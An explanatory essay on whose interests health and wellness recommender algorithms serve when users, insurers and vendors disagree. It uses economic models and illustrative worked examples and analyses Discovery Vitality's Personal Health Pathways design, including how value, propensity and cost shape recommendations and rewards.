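# Whose objective health and wellness algorithms pursue when users, insurers and vendors want different things

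## The products, the parties and three senses of "objective"

Health and wellness algorithms are programs that turn data about a person's body and habits into advice. The data come from a watch, ring or wristband, a phone, questionnaires and, increasingly, medical records. The advice may be a score, a reminder to walk, a suggestion to book a screening test, or a conversation with a "coach" built on a large language model. Samsung's Health Assistant, which reached US users in a test version in July 2026, is a typical example. It combines records of sleep, activity, nutrition, mindfulness and vital signs, and computes a daily "Energy Score" from the previous day's activity, sleep and sleeping heart rate (Pennic, 2026, *Samsung Health Assistant Beta Launches in US with Xealth Integration*).

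A recommender is the part of such a program that chooses which health action, message or product to show a person. The industry calls the single step it shows a member next the "next best action". That term doesn't specify whose interest the choice serves, and the person who follows the advice is often not the one who pays for it. An insurer or employer may pay, and the vendor (the company that makes or runs the device, app or coach) has its own interest in revenue. Economists call a party on whose behalf someone acts a principal, and a recommender can have several principals at once. These principals agree on many things, and all of them would probably like a heavy smoker to quit. Their interests differ on smaller matters, such as whether today's prompt should be a blood test, a walk, a purchase or nothing.

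### Rewards from an insurer

Discovery, a South African financial group, runs Vitality, a programme with more than 50 million members in 36 countries. Members earn a status, which brings rewards, through activities such as exercising and completing health assessments. Discovery's benefits sheet for University of Cape Town staff lists 75% off gym memberships, 25% back on healthy groceries, half-price films, an Apple Watch that members can fully fund through the programme, and up to half of their life-insurance premiums back every five years. These rewards are member incentives, meaning points, cash, discounts or prizes that a person receives for completing an action.

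Members pay premiums and, in South Africa, a monthly Vitality fee. Moonstone's *Behind the rewards, a much bigger Vitality business*, an account of Discovery's results for the year to June 2026, puts the fees from members of the group's main medical scheme at R2.5 billion. Discovery says it returned R17.2 billion to clients over the same year, and that changes in behaviour saved it R2.2 billion in claims. For comparison, the group's operating profit was R17.75 billion.

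The larger gain is in the insurance business. Moonstone explains that Discovery, in its accounts, says integrating its products helps attract healthier-than-average customers. Moonstone also explains that a policyholder's Vitality status directly affects the assumptions about claims, premiums and lapses (customers dropping their cover) that Discovery uses to value its insurance contracts. In its *FY2026 annual financial statements* (2026), Discovery promises better health for clients and, in the same sentence, "superior actuarial dynamics for the insurer".

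An insurer can get those dynamics by making its members healthier, or by attracting and keeping people who were already healthy, which improves nobody's health. The second effect is called selection, meaning a difference between groups that comes from who joins rather than what the programme does. It makes the industry's favourite statistics hard to interpret. Discovery (2026) reports that engaged life-insurance clients "add an average six years to their lives" compared with clients who are not engaged. The comparison is between members with Gold and Diamond status and inactive members with Blue status. Fit people can reach Gold easily and seriously ill people may find it impossible, so part of the six-year difference would exist without Vitality, but the comparison cannot show how much. When Discovery's chief executive, Adrian Gore, presented the group's interim results, he credited the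 life insurer's profit growth partly to Vitality. Moonstone's *Discovery posts strong interim results as bank turns profitable* adds that engagement was rising particularly among healthier members, which benefits the insurer whether engagement improves health or healthier people engage more.

The member gets the discounts, motivation to exercise and perhaps better health. In return, the member pays the fee, gives up time and some pleasures, and shares data. Several Swiss health insurers offer apps that pay customers for sharing records of their behaviour. Martani, Shaw and Elger (2019), in *Stay fit or get bit*, examined these apps and raised four concerns: whether customers know what the data are for, whether insurers will discriminate among them, how being quantified affects people, and whether paying active customers strains the solidarity on which health insurance depends.

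### An employer's programme run by a contractor

In the United States, many people get health insurance through their job, and the employer, or an insurer it has hired, brings in a specialist company to run a wellness or prevention programme. The state of Kentucky offers its employees a diabetes prevention programme from Lark, which sells AI health coaching. According to the Kentucky Personnel Cabinet's *Diabetes Prevention Program*, employees and their adult dependants pay nothing, receive a digital scale and may earn a Fitbit activity tracker "with ongoing participation". In a presentation for the Kentucky plan, Lark describes its coach as "like texting with a friend" and says members who met the official criteria for the programme had lost an average of 5.3% of their weight after twelve months.

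According to a flyer for staff at Palomar College in California (Lark, 2024), the conditions for the free tracker vary by health plan and may include weighing in, completing "missions" with the digital coach, and logging activity or meals. These are all forms of engagement, meaning use of the product, such as opening the app, wearing the device or responding to messages. Rewarding engagement is defensible, since nobody can coach a person who never takes part. But the purpose of the programme is to prevent diabetes, and an employee can log every meal for a year without reducing their risk of it.

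An employer that pays its staff's medical costs saves money if those costs fall. If nothing changes, it loses the fee, but it still has a benefit to mention to recruits. The contractor's incentives depend on its contract. A fee per enrolled employee rewards it for signing people up, and a fee per active user rewards it for getting them to use the app daily. A fee for weight lost comes closest to the program's purpose, but it also gives the contractor a reason to sign up the people most likely to lose weight anyway. The employee spends time instead of money, and gives details of weight, meals and stress to a company the employer chose. Some will consider sharing those details a real drawback even if no manager ever sees them.

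### A device or app that the user buys

WHOOP, founded at Harvard in 2012, makes a sensor band and sells it by membership. Holmes (2025) told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Holmes Testimony* that the firm began by helping athletes, mostly through scores that combine physiological measurements into a single figure, such as its Recovery Score. The most expensive membership costs $359 a year and adds heart screening and blood pressure estimates (Washenko, 2026, *Why would you pay $359 for the most expensive Whoop membership?*). WHOOP also sells laboratory tests, from about $150. In August 2026 it began selling these to people who do not own the band and added a test that screens for many cancers at once (McNeal, 2026, *WHOOP unlocks its advanced lab testing for everyone to use*).

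Here the user is the customer and can cancel if dissatisfied, which brings the vendor's interests closer to the user's. They still differ in places, since the vendor loses a renewal when a member learns to sleep well and no longer needs a nightly score. A vendor that sells tests also has a reason to find that a test is warranted, and the buyer may get an early diagnosis or may have paid for a false alarm.

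Other vendors give the software away. Samsung earns its money from phones, watches and rings, and its health features have been free. Asia Business Daily's *Park Heonsu, Head of MX Division Digital Health Team, Press Conference* quotes him as saying in 2025 that the company would settle a revenue policy once it had released more features, and that sales to other businesses might follow from an acquisition. The app also carries workouts from a partner, iFIT. HIT Consultant reports that users get one free video a month in each of seven categories, to encourage them to try and adopt iFIT's service. Advertising goes further, because a third party pays for the user's attention. The vendor can then earn money from the time users spend in the app and from choosing which product appears beside a poor sleep score. Users provide their attention and data, and may never learn that the placement was sold.

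### The market in late 2026

Discovery is spending heavily on a system it calls Vitality AI, and other insurers, device makers and public payers have also moved towards AI coaching. Oscar Health, a US insurer with about two million members, offers them Oswell, an agent running on OpenAI's technology that explains test results, checks drug interactions, helps with refills and recommends doctors in Oscar's own network (Oscar Health, *Oscar Unveils New Choices and AI Tools*, 2025). Farooqui (2026) reported in October, in *Samsung Health now offers US users AI-backed diabetes prevention and support*, that Samsung and Lark had added AI-backed diabetes prevention and support for chronic illness to the Samsung Health app for US users. WHOOP has entered Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, with an offer that Fitt Insider's *Wearables Push Into Medicare* (2026)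 describes as a free strap, a free membership and a blood pressure cuff.

With Oswell, the user's interest in good advice can conflict with their interest in privacy. Health plans have usually learned about new members from claims that arrive weeks or months after treatment. *Oscar Health and HealthEx Leverage TEFCA Individual Access* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Oscar's members can now let the app collect their records from hospitals, clinics and laboratories when they first set up an account. The member gets better answers, and the insurer can have a medical history on the first day of cover. US law bars insurers in this market from setting premiums by health status, but that rule does not settle how the history might shape what an app recommends.

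The Medicare offers run through ACCESS, a payment experiment that began in July 2026. According to CMS, the agency that administers Medicare, traditional payment covers particular activities or devices, while ACCESS pays a recurring amount for managing a patient's condition and ties it to measured results, such as blood pressure. Jones Day's *ACCESS Granted* (2026) reports that the rate is between $90 and $420 per patient a year, half of it paid in monthly instalments. Medicare withholds the other half until the end of the year, and the provider can recover all of it if at least half of its patients reach their target. WHOOP (2026) says that its affiliated medical practice will cover patients' share of the cost. Lark (2026) values its ACCESS programme at $900 a year, which is more than twice the top rate and so is best read as a list price.

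Paying for results changes what the vendor has to deliver. In November, WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, said that the company saw its highest engagement among people over 65. Health Data Management's *WHOOP says its most engaged members are 65 or older* (2026) points out that Ahmed did not say how WHOOP measures engagement, and that hours of wear don't show whether anyone's blood pressure improved. ACCESS pays for blood pressure results, but a provider's interests can still differ from its patients'. A provider just short of this type of threshold gains most from the patient who has almost reached the target, and little from the one who is furthest from it and may need the most help. CMS raises the threshold with each year of participation and plans to publish results adjusted for how ill each provider's patients were, which should make it harder to look good by enrolling patients who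 are easier to treat.

### Stated, encoded and revealed objectives

The parties' financial interests show what each would like the software to recommend, but not what the software is doing. Describing that requires distinguishing three senses of "objective". The stated objective is what the operator says the system is for, as in Gore's account of Vitality, that when people make better decisions "everyone benefits". The encoded objective is the quantity the software is built or trained to increase. The revealed objective is the goal that best explains the system's recommendations, whatever anyone said or intended.

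AI safety researchers have made a similar distinction. In the first post on a new blog by the AI company DeepMind (announced in *New DeepMind AI Safety Research Blog*), Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini distinguished three kinds of specification in 2018. The "ideal specification" is, in Analytics India Magazine's gloss, the designer's wishes. Engineers use the "design specification" to build the system, and the "revealed specification" describes how it behaves. A stated objective differs from an ideal specification because a company can say one thing and wish for another. The gap between specifications can also arise without machine learning. Alexander (2018) observed in *AI and safety* that it is not restricted even to software, and a hand-written table of reward points also has an encoded objective.

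Engineers encode objectives in several ways. A predictive model has a label, the measured outcome it is trained to predict, such as a member's medical costs next year. An algorithm that learns by trial and error has a reward signal, the number it adjusts itself to increase. This signal can be quite separate from the incentive a member receives. For example, a member might collect 100 points for a walk while the algorithm records a reward of 1 because the member opened the message. Many recommenders also estimate a propensity, the probability that a person will complete an action if the app recommends it.

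Nearly all of these quantities are measurable proxies for what matters, such as steps for fitness and cost for illness. Fierce Healthcare's *Oscar Health builds AI 'superagent,' experiments with GPT-5 for new features* reports that Oscar judges its AI agent on factual accuracy, depth, relevance, clarity and friendliness of tone. These are sensible criteria for an answer, but they don't include the member's health.

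Oscar's rewards scheme, Unlocks, gives members perks for healthy actions and also for digital chores such as setting up automatic payment or going paperless. A hypothetical app from another insurer, with the same mix of rewards, shows how the three objectives can differ within one app. Its stated objective is better health, and one of its members has diabetes and is overdue for an eye examination. All the numbers in this example are invented.

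| Possible recommendation | Propensity | Health benefit if done (points) | Insurer's saving this year if done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the eye examination | 10% | 50 | −$120 |
| Take a 20-minute walk | 40% | 2 | $0 |
| Switch to paperless billing | 70% | 0 | $10 |

Multiplying benefit by propensity gives the examination 5 points, the walk 0.8 and paperless billing 0, so the examination ranks first under the stated objective. But suppose the engineers built the recommender to maximise completed actions. That encoded objective depends only on propensity, so it ranks paperless billing first, the walk second and the examination last. The insurer's expected savings follow the same order: $7 for billing, nothing for the walk and a loss of $12 for the examination. An outsider who saw only the recommendations could reasonably conclude that the app exists to save the insurer money this year, although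 nobody entered a dollar figure into it.

The outsider's conclusion is wrong about the code, but it fits the evidence because two encoded objectives, completed actions and short-term savings, produce the same list here. An action that members readily take but that costs the insurer money, such as claiming a free pair of glasses, would distinguish them. A recommender that maximises completions would put the glasses near the top, and one that minimises this year's costs would put them near the bottom.

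The table also contains a conflict case, a situation in which the principals would rank the available recommendations differently. A member who cares about health would rank the actions in the reverse of the order that suits the insurer's budget for the year. An insurer that expected to keep the member for ten years might rank them differently, since an examination now can prevent a much larger bill later. If everyone had preferred the walk, a prompt to walk would have been equally consistent with serving the member, the insurer or the vendor.

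## Economic theory: when user, insurer and vendor want different advice

Economists worked out much of this problem for doctors before health apps existed. Ellis and McGuire (1986), in *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement*, modelled a physician who decides how much hospital care a patient receives and acts for both the patient and the hospital. The physician values a dollar of benefit to the patient as much as α dollars of hospital profit. Medicare had recently begun to pay hospitals a fixed sum per case, so the hospital bore the cost of every extra X-ray or night in bed. Under that kind of payment, the physician adds care until α times the benefit of one more unit equals its cost. The patient gets the efficient amount if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, the physician stops when another dollar of care would still bring the patient two dollars of benefit. Under the older system, which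 reimbursed whatever hospitals spent, any physician with some regard for the patient would add care until more did no good, which is more than the efficient amount. Ellis and McGuire thought α was most likely between 0 and 1, because hospitals have power over the physicians who depend on them.

### The recommender's choice as a weighted sum

A health recommender faces a similar choice with more parties. Computer scientists call the general problem multistakeholder recommendation. In an ordinary recommender, if a user likes one item at least as much as another, the first should score at least as high. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, define a multistakeholder recommender as one that drops this condition, so that its ranking represents the interests of several parties and no longer just predicts what the user would prefer. This is common in commerce,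 where a retailer may promote its more profitable products through "business rules" that sit on top of the personalised ranking. Abdollahpouri (2019), in *Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems*, wrote one such score as the user's likely interest in an item plus a system objective multiplied by a number, λ, that sets how much the objective counts. Other parties' interests can go into the system's term, but for a health app it is clearer to keep them apart:

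score = (user weight × value to user) + (insurer weight × value to insurer) + (vendor weight × value to vendor)

The three weights add up to 1, and the recommender shows the action with the highest score. An employer that pays its staff's medical costs takes the insurer's place in the formula. The formula describes a revealed objective, even if nobody wrote it into the software, and it fits any recommender that trades the parties' interests against each other at a constant rate. All the values must be in the same unit, such as dollars, because doubling every figure for the insurer has the same effect as doubling its weight.

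Abdollahpouri and colleagues point out that in health, people's short-term preferences can conflict with their long-term well-being, and that advice too far from what they like will not persuade them. In what follows, the value of an action to the user means how highly a well-informed person would rate it on reflection, adjusted for the chance that the user carries it out.

### An invented example with five actions

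Suppose an app can show a member one of five prompts. All the figures below are invented.

| Action | Value to user | Value to insurer | Value to vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a daily walk | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Book a cancer screening | 8 | −2 | 1 |
| Start an expensive but beneficial therapy | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Buy the vendor's blood panel | −2 | −1 | 8 |
| Take an in-app quiz | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The therapy works, but it costs the insurer far more than it saves. The screening costs money now and saves money later, when many members will have moved to another insurer. The blood panel is unlikely to find anything useful in this member. The member pays for the panel, and the insurer pays for some of the follow-up appointments. The quiz brings people back to the app. The user, insurer and vendor would therefore rank these four options very differently.

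| Rank | User | Insurer | Vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Therapy | Walk | Blood panel |
| 2 | Screening | Quiz | Quiz |
| 3 | Walk | Blood panel | Walk |
| 4 | Quiz | Screening | Screening |
| 5 | Blood panel | Therapy | Therapy |

If only the user counts, the app recommends the therapy. If the insurer has weight w and the user has the rest, the therapy scores 10 − 20w and the screening 8 − 10w, so the screening ranks first once w passes 0.2. The walk, which scores 4 − 2w, overtakes the screening at 0.5. If the vendor shares the weight with the user instead, the therapy ranks first until the vendor's weight reaches 0.6, when the blood panel replaces it. The insurer needs much less weight than the vendor to displace the therapy because it has much more to lose from it. A recommender that gives the insurer only a little weight could therefore give sound advice on most days and still go wrong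 on the most expensive decisions.

With equal weights, the walk scores highest, narrowly ahead of the screening. It is only the user's third choice, worth 4 to them compared with 10 for the therapy. But few users would complain about being told to go for a walk, and those who never saw the therapy would have no reason to suspect they had missed a better option.

With these figures, at least two of the parties disagree about each of the ten possible pairs of actions, so every pair is a conflict case. On a real menu, all three would agree about some pairs. In this example, the user and the insurer agree on three pairs, such as preferring the walk to the quiz, so an app's choice of the walk over the quiz shows only that the vendor's weight is below some limit. The choice between the screening and the walk reveals more about how the app weighs the member's health against the insurer's budget,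 and from enough such choices an auditor could in principle infer the weights.

### Why some parties get more weight than others

A vendor will tend to give weight to whoever can reward it. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) provided the standard model of several principals who separately try to influence one agent. The principals cannot see what the agent does, so each offers a payment that depends on the outcome, and the agent cares only about the total payment. In delegated common agency, the principals choose to give a decision to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they share a broker. A coaching contractor hired by several insurers is an example. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already holds the decision and others try to influence it, as when state and federal governments tax the same firm. A watch maker whose customers' insurers start to pay for steps is closer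 to this second type.

Bernheim and Whinston proved that whatever action the agent takes, the principals together pay the least that would induce it. But principals acting separately are sure to reach the result they would have agreed on together only in special cases, such as when the agent is risk-neutral or does not care which action it takes. Otherwise they usually fall short of it. When the outcome depends on the agent's effort, they tend to free-ride. If three insurers share a contractor, for example, each weighs a third of the gain from better coaching against the full cost of encouraging it.

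These results concern what is efficient for the parties that offer payments. A member who gets the app free through work offers none, and so is not a principal in the formal sense. In a companion paper, *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986), each bidder names a price for every action the decision-maker could take, and the decision-maker picks the action that pays best after its own costs. Some of the possible outcomes are wasteful. But when the bids reflect how much each bidder prefers one action to another, the winning action has the highest combined value to the bidders and the decision-maker. That combined value weights the bidders and the decision-maker equally and gives no weight to anyone else.

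The member can still matter indirectly, because losing users hurts the vendor. In *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, Burke (2017) argues that recommenders in general must ultimately maximise the system owner's utility, but that this utility depends on the other parties, since a job seeker who gets poor recommendations may ignore them or go to a competitor.

### When the system measures the wrong thing

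Even a vendor that gave all the weight to the user's interests could recommend the wrong action, because the formula needs a value for each action and health is hard to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied a worker who divides limited attention among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

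In the model, if the employer can measure the first task perfectly and the second not at all, the best bonus for the first task equals the marginal value of work on it minus the value of the work it displaces on the second. That bonus is zero or negative if the displaced work is worth as much or more. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that a fixed wage with no bonus is best when the job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the worker can shift effort freely between the two. They used this result to explain why home remodelling contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and homeowners hate them.

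A coaching contractor paid for each logged meal has a reason to focus on getting meals logged and neglect a member who needs to talk about drinking. A fixed fee might help, but only if, as Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume, people will do some work without a bonus. A contractor's staff may well do so, but a learning algorithm has no comparable inclination, so anything its reward signal leaves out will improve only by accident.

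Engagement is the most tempting measure, because every app records it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, asked what happens when a platform wants nothing except its users' welfare but can see only how long they stay. Their user has two decision-making systems. System 1 is impulsive and goes straight on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p. The paper calls p the "moreishness" of the content, as with crisps. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. It gains an average value v from each item, while giving up W, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Once System 2 has had enough, the user can leave only when System 1 loses interest. The average session and the user's average net benefit are therefore:

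items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Moreishness lengthens the session and lowers the user's net gain. Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8 (again invented). When p is zero, the user looks at five items on average and gains 2.5. When p is 0.5, the session grows to six items and the gain falls to 1.5. When p is about 0.71, the session reaches 7.5 items and the user gains nothing. If p is any higher, System 2 stops opening the app and engagement drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

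If the platform instead raises the quality of its content, increasing v and q, sessions and welfare both rise. In both cases, the platform sees only longer sessions, so it cannot tell which kind of improvement it has made. The model describes feeds of posts and videos, and it applies better to quizzes and conversational AI coaches than to a sleep score that takes five seconds to read. A health vendor also has less excuse than a video site for relying on session length, since it can often measure something closer to the benefit, such as blood pressure.

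### Five predictions

*Algorithms will promote costly, beneficial care too little wherever the party that pays for care has influence.* Comparing treatments of similar benefit and different cost would test this prediction. GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity, are a real counterpart to the therapy in the example. PHTI's *Employer Approaches to GLP-1 Coverage* (2025) reports that fewer than one in five US employers cover them for weight loss, and that their cost exceeds any other medical savings over the three to four years most workers keep the same employer's insurance. But according to Mayer (2026), the consultancy Aon found that people who kept taking the drugs for weight loss had 3–7% lower medical costs within 18 months. Those people may differ from people who stopped, however, and the saving helps the employer only if it exceeds the price of the drug. An employer's wellness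 app that never mentioned GLP-1s would fit the prediction, but the omission might also reflect medical caution, so an auditor would need to look at members for whom the clinical case is clear.

*Insurers will prefer savings that arrive before the member leaves.* Herring (2010), in *Suboptimal provision of preventive healthcare due to expected enrollee turnover*, explains that insurers pay for prevention now, but the savings come later and may go to a competitor, so insurers free-ride on each other. Li (2023), in *Commitment, Competition, and Preventive Care Provision*, tested this on the US exchanges where individuals buy their own cover. People often leave an exchange plan when they find a job with insurance, so Li used hiring trends to isolate changes in turnover. A one-percentage-point increase in turnover cut insurers' spending on prevention by $5.31 per member. Insurers kept an average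 of only 53% of their members from one year to the next. If that rate applied every year, a $1,000 saving that arrived after three renewals would be worth about $149 to the insurer that paid for it. The true figure is probably higher, because people who have stayed once are more likely to stay again. A recommender built for such an insurer would probably push flu vaccinations harder than screening for slow-growing cancers, especially where turnover is high.

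*Programmes will appeal most to people who are already healthy.* An action's value to the insurer includes its effect on who joins and who stays. Li describes a prisoner's dilemma in which insurers can do better by taking healthy members from each other than by investing in health. Chan (2026) adds in *Risk Design* that the best prevention package may attract the people most likely to need it, so competing plans may have to weaken it. This problem arises only when high-risk people value the package more than others do. Excellent support for people with kidney disease would therefore be riskier for an insurer to advertise than a discount on running shoes. If selection matters, insurers can be expected to make their most generous offers to the groups that are cheapest to insure, even where other groups' health would improve more.

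*Recommenders will favour acts they can measure.* Relative to the benefits, they are likely to recommend walking, logging meals and completing questionnaires more often than seeing friends or drinking less. Adding a sensor is also likely to change the advice. If an app begins to promote sleep soon after its maker adds sleep tracking, without new evidence that sleep matters more, the tracking is probably the reason.

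*Vendors will recommend what they sell.* Given users with the same readings, an app is likely to recommend a blood panel more often if its maker sells blood tests. Insurers can do this too. Healthcare Economist (2026) cites research in Chile that found insurers steering patients to hospitals they owned. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, found a notice at the bottom of a Spotify page saying that commercial considerations may influence its recommendations. They describe this degree of openness as rare.

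### When the parties' interests coincide

The main objection to this analysis is that such conflicts are exceptions. Most people who walk more, stop smoking and take their blood pressure pills are better off, and so are their insurers. Some insurers market this argument as "shared value". Economic theory allows for such common interests. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent who shares the principal's objective does what the principal wants on a fixed wage, without incentive pay.

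The advice an insurer prefers depends heavily on how long members stay. If the member in the example will keep the same insurer for decades, so that the screening is worth 3 to the insurer instead of −2, the screening becomes the insurer's first choice and ranks first for any insurer weight above about 0.13. Annual figures also overstate the damage from turnover. *Trends in Disenrollment and Reenrollment Within US Commercial Health Insurance Plans, 2006-2018* followed about three million people with cover through an employer, along with their dependants. Schnettler reports in *Large portion of people who leave their insurance plan re-enroll* that slightly more than a third of those who left came back within five years, so an insurer may recover some of what it spends on people it loses.

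An insurer also has a reason to recommend care that saves it money quickly. Handel, Holmes and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Insurers in Health Care Spending and Production* that insurers in Utah that increased their members' use of medicines also reduced their medical costs. An insurer does not always gain by spending less, however. US law requires insurers to spend a minimum share of premiums on medical care, so an insurer already at the minimum cannot keep what it saves. Insurers that own clinics may be able to get around this rule, according to Healthcare Economist. A life insurer does not pay for the therapy and gains if the member lives longer, so it might put the therapy first, as the user does. A group like Discovery, which has both health and life insurance businesses, has both sets of incentives.

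None of this brings the vendor's interests into line. The usual answer, that dissatisfied users will leave, works for faults users can see, such as too many quizzes, but works badly for advice they never receive. Li estimated that consumers' willingness to pay for preventive care is too small to matter economically, so an insurer that neglects screening will lose few customers over it. Handel and colleagues found that employers, who choose on their staff's behalf, do not pick the plans that would reduce costs for their own employees.

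## Design documents: how Discovery and Vitality rank health actions

Discovery's white paper *Optimising shared-value through Personal Health Pathways* (2024) explains how the company's software ranks health actions. Insurers rarely explain this. The software, Personal Health Pathways, went live in January 2025 as a recommender for the 2.2 million adults in Discovery Health Medical Scheme, the largest South African medical scheme that anyone may join. By May 2026, 650,000 members had activated it, according to Discovery Health's *HealthTrend26* (2026). In TechCentral's interview *Derek Wilcocks on how AI personalised Vitality*, Discovery's group chief information officer says every member had the same targets for most of Vitality's history, but the app can now suggest a walk, a glucose test or a cancer screening instead of a run.

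The design is spreading to other countries. Vitality (2025) announced in November that it was building a platform called Vitality AI with Google, for health and life insurance. Health & Protection's *Vitality Health and Life see premium income and profits rise* reports that the platform launched in the UK in the first half of 2026. In a brochure for insurers, Vitality describes a recommender that, like the one in the white paper, uses each action's effect on a member's long-term health and how likely the member is to complete it. The white paper is partly a sales document and omits most of the equations, but it contains enough detail to reconstruct much of the encoded objective.

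### From a member's records to three prompts

A value model estimates how much difference an action would make to a particular member. Discovery uses the example of an overweight 50-year-old man with diabetes and high cholesterol. The candidate actions include a flu vaccination, a colon cancer screening, a visit to a podiatrist, a walking target and an HbA1c test, which shows average blood sugar over roughly the past three months. The model takes in demographics, chronic conditions, past claims, clinical features and the actions each member has completed. It also takes in each member's estimated propensity to complete an action, presumably to compare members who completed it with members who were about equally likely to but did not.

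A separate propensity model predicts whether the member will complete each action, using age, gender, Vitality status, health conditions and claims in an earlier period. Emile Stipp, who runs Vitality AI, told Thomas that the model has to keep learning from what members do and fail to do (*Vitality launches AI insights and platform with Google*, 2025).

The system then combines the two estimates. Ron Whelan, Discovery Health's chief executive, told TechCentral in March 2025 that it recommends the highest-value action with the greatest chance of completion. This could mean that it multiplies value by propensity, which is the obvious method and the one in the earlier eye-examination example, or that it discards unlikely actions and sorts the rest by value. Multiplication could still put a colonoscopy near the top for someone who will probably refuse it, because the potential benefit is so large,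 whereas a cut-off would remove it.

The app shows up to two health actions and always one exercise action, according to Discovery's *Frequently asked questions*. A walk and a cancer screening therefore never compete for the same place, unlike in the earlier example with five actions, where a walk displaced a screening. Each action has a deadline. A member can tap an action to see why it matters, or postpone a health action for up to three months, but can dismiss an action permanently only for a medical reason. Someone who doesn't want a test has to keep postponing it or let it expire. The propensity model would then have evidence that the member is unlikely to take the test, but not that the member had considered it and decided against it.

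### A reward that rises with value and falls with propensity

Members earn rewards for completing actions, and the size of the reward also varies by member. Discovery says the reward rises in proportion to an action's value and falls as the member's propensity to complete it rises, because people who are unlikely to act face higher barriers and need more encouragement. The cost of the reward must not exceed the value of the habit it helps to form. Discovery's *Take control of your health journey with Personal Health Pathways* lists maximum rewards of R500 for a health action, R100 for an exercise action and R10,000 per family per year, paid into a fund that covers day-to-day medical expenses.

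The simplest formula that fits this description is:

reward = k × value ÷ propensity

Here k is a constant that sets how generous the scheme is. Suppose k is 0.1 and two invented members, Lindiwe and Johan, both have diabetes and are due for an HbA1c test. Lindiwe's diabetes is poorly controlled and she often misses tests, while Johan's is well controlled and he rarely misses one.

| | Lindiwe | Johan |
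|---|---|---|
| Value of the test | R800 | R400 |
| Propensity | 20% | 80% |
| Calculation | 0.1 × 800 ÷ 0.2 | 0.1 × 400 ÷ 0.8 |
| Reward | R400 | R50 |

Lindiwe's reward is eight times Johan's, because the test is worth twice as much in her case and she is a quarter as likely to take it. If her propensity were 10%, the formula would give R800, but the published maximum would limit the reward to R500.

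This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, since a large payment to Johan would mostly reward something he was going to do anyway. He may still feel penalised for looking after himself. A member who worked out the rule could also skip a few tests to be offered a larger payment.

An action with a larger reward can rank lower. If the system multiplies value by propensity, Lindiwe's test, which carries a R400 reward, scores 160. A flu vaccination worth R300 that she is 60% likely to accept scores 180 and ranks above the test, although the reward for the vaccination would be only R50. With two places for health actions, she would probably see both. If a third action also scored above 160, she would not see the test or its reward.

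A person's propensity to act is also different from their responsiveness to money. Without a reward, the expected value of Lindiwe's test is R160. With a R400 reward, the scheme keeps R400 of the R800 each time someone like her takes the test, so the reward pays for itself only if it raises her chance of going from 20% to more than 40%. Johan's R50 reward would have to raise his chance from 80% to more than 91%. Vitality says its data cover people's "propensity for incentives", so Vitality AI may take this responsiveness into account. The white paper does not explain whether the original system does.

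### Where cost enters

The ranking depends on what "value" means. The white paper's text defines it as an action's contribution to improving long-term health, but its diagram gives the value model's outcome as "Health cost reduction (t1)", where t1 is the period after the member completes the action. If the diagram is accurate, the model's label is a financial measure, and the system treats an action as healthy to the extent that it reduces spending.

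Cost also enters through the Clinical Habit Index, which measures how consistently a person with a chronic condition follows the recommended care. Each action has a cycle, such as monthly for collecting medicine and twice a year for an HbA1c test. The index looks at up to three past cycles, because members with diabetes who completed an action in all three had, on average, an 80% chance of completing it in the next one. For each action, the software divides completed cycles by the number the member could have completed (at most three), multiplies the result by a weight, and adds up the results:

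Clinical Habit Index = sum of (weight × completed cycles ÷ possible cycles)

The weights add up to 1 and reflect each action's economic impact. A score of 0.67 or more counts as a strong habit, which only about 13% of the scheme's members with diabetes have. If the economic weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a hypothetical member who collected medicine in all three cycles, had an HbA1c test in two of them and never had a cholesterol test would score 0.7, a strong habit. With equal weights, the same member would score 0.56, a medium habit. A doctor might choose weights close to the economic ones, but Discovery does not publish its weights or compare them with clinical ones.

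Discovery also uses cost in its research on illness, or morbidity, which it measures as the cost of hospital care. The group's more recent descriptions use similar terms. Thomas reports Stipp as saying that causal models estimate what will happen if a member's behaviour changes or stays the same, and that the system then turns the result into "insurance value". Vitality's *Insuring Healthy Futures* (2023) had already listed models that translate behaviour into insurance risk scores among the technology its programmes require. In its results for the year to June 2026, Discovery presented lower claims as evidence of value for customers.

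The white paper's summary, however, says that the recommendations aim to reduce illness and deaths as well as costs. One of its diagrams puts q<sub>x</sub>, the actuarial symbol for the probability of dying within a year, next to the choice of actions. The production system may combine several outcomes, or Discovery may have drawn the value model's diagram imprecisely. If deaths and costs both count, somebody has had to decide how many rand preventing a death is worth, and the documents do not give the figure.

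A literal cost label would work worst for care that is expensive but worth having. Suppose Lindiwe's sight is blurred, and a visit to an optometrist has a 30% chance of leading to cataract surgery. Discovery Health says a cataract admission costs R36,000 on average, so prompting her to go would cost the scheme an expected R10,800 for surgery alone. Unless better sight saved that much elsewhere, the value model would give the visit a negative value and put it at the bottom of her list. Yet Discovery Health describes cataract surgery as high-value care with immediate impact. The same problem could arise with hip and knee replacements, which cost an average of R180,600.

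The scheme does pay for such care. In 2025 it spent more than R3 billion on joint replacements, cataract surgery, rehabilitation and fertility treatment. It is unclear whether the recommender would ever prompt a member to seek it. People with painful hips usually go to a doctor without a prompt, so omitting this care probably does less harm than omitting a cancer screening would.

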